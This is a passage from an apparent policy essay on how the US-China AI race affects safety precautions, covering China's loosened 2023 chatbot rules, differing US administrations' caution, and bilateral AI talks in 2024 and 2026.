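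Beijing's chatbot rules fit the theory better. Regulators published a strict draft in April 2023, after ChatGPT had shown how far behind Chinese companies were. It would have made developers guarantee that their training data was accurate. The final version, three months later, required only effective steps to improve the data, and it exempted systems not offered to the public. Chinese companies and scholars had lobbied for the changes, and economic growth was weak, so the American lead was probably one reason among several. Political censorship stayed in place, which suggests that the Party will loosen some safeguards to compete, but not those that protect its rule.

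The first and third rows are a problem for the prediction that a comfortable leader will be careful. Biden's officials used a little of their lead for precautions, and Trump's have so far tried to avoid using any. They may not feel comfortable, particularly if they share Congressman McCaul's low estimate of the American lead. Trump may also think that losing to China would be worse than most accidents, which is a high *e* in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Or a president may have less influence on the pace of development than the competing companies do.

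Washington held AI talks with Beijing in 2024 and 2026, when it felt fairly secure, and apparently held none of substance in 2025. This pattern fits Aschenbrenner's idea that a state can negotiate better from strength, but two cases can't establish it, and both times the leaders had wider reasons to improve relations. China took part in both sets of talks while it was behind.

Every promise so far concerns how the two countries will use AI or what they will tell each other. Neither government has offered to train a smaller model or delay a release if the other does the same, although their leaders had the chance to do so in talks that covered AI in September and November 2026.
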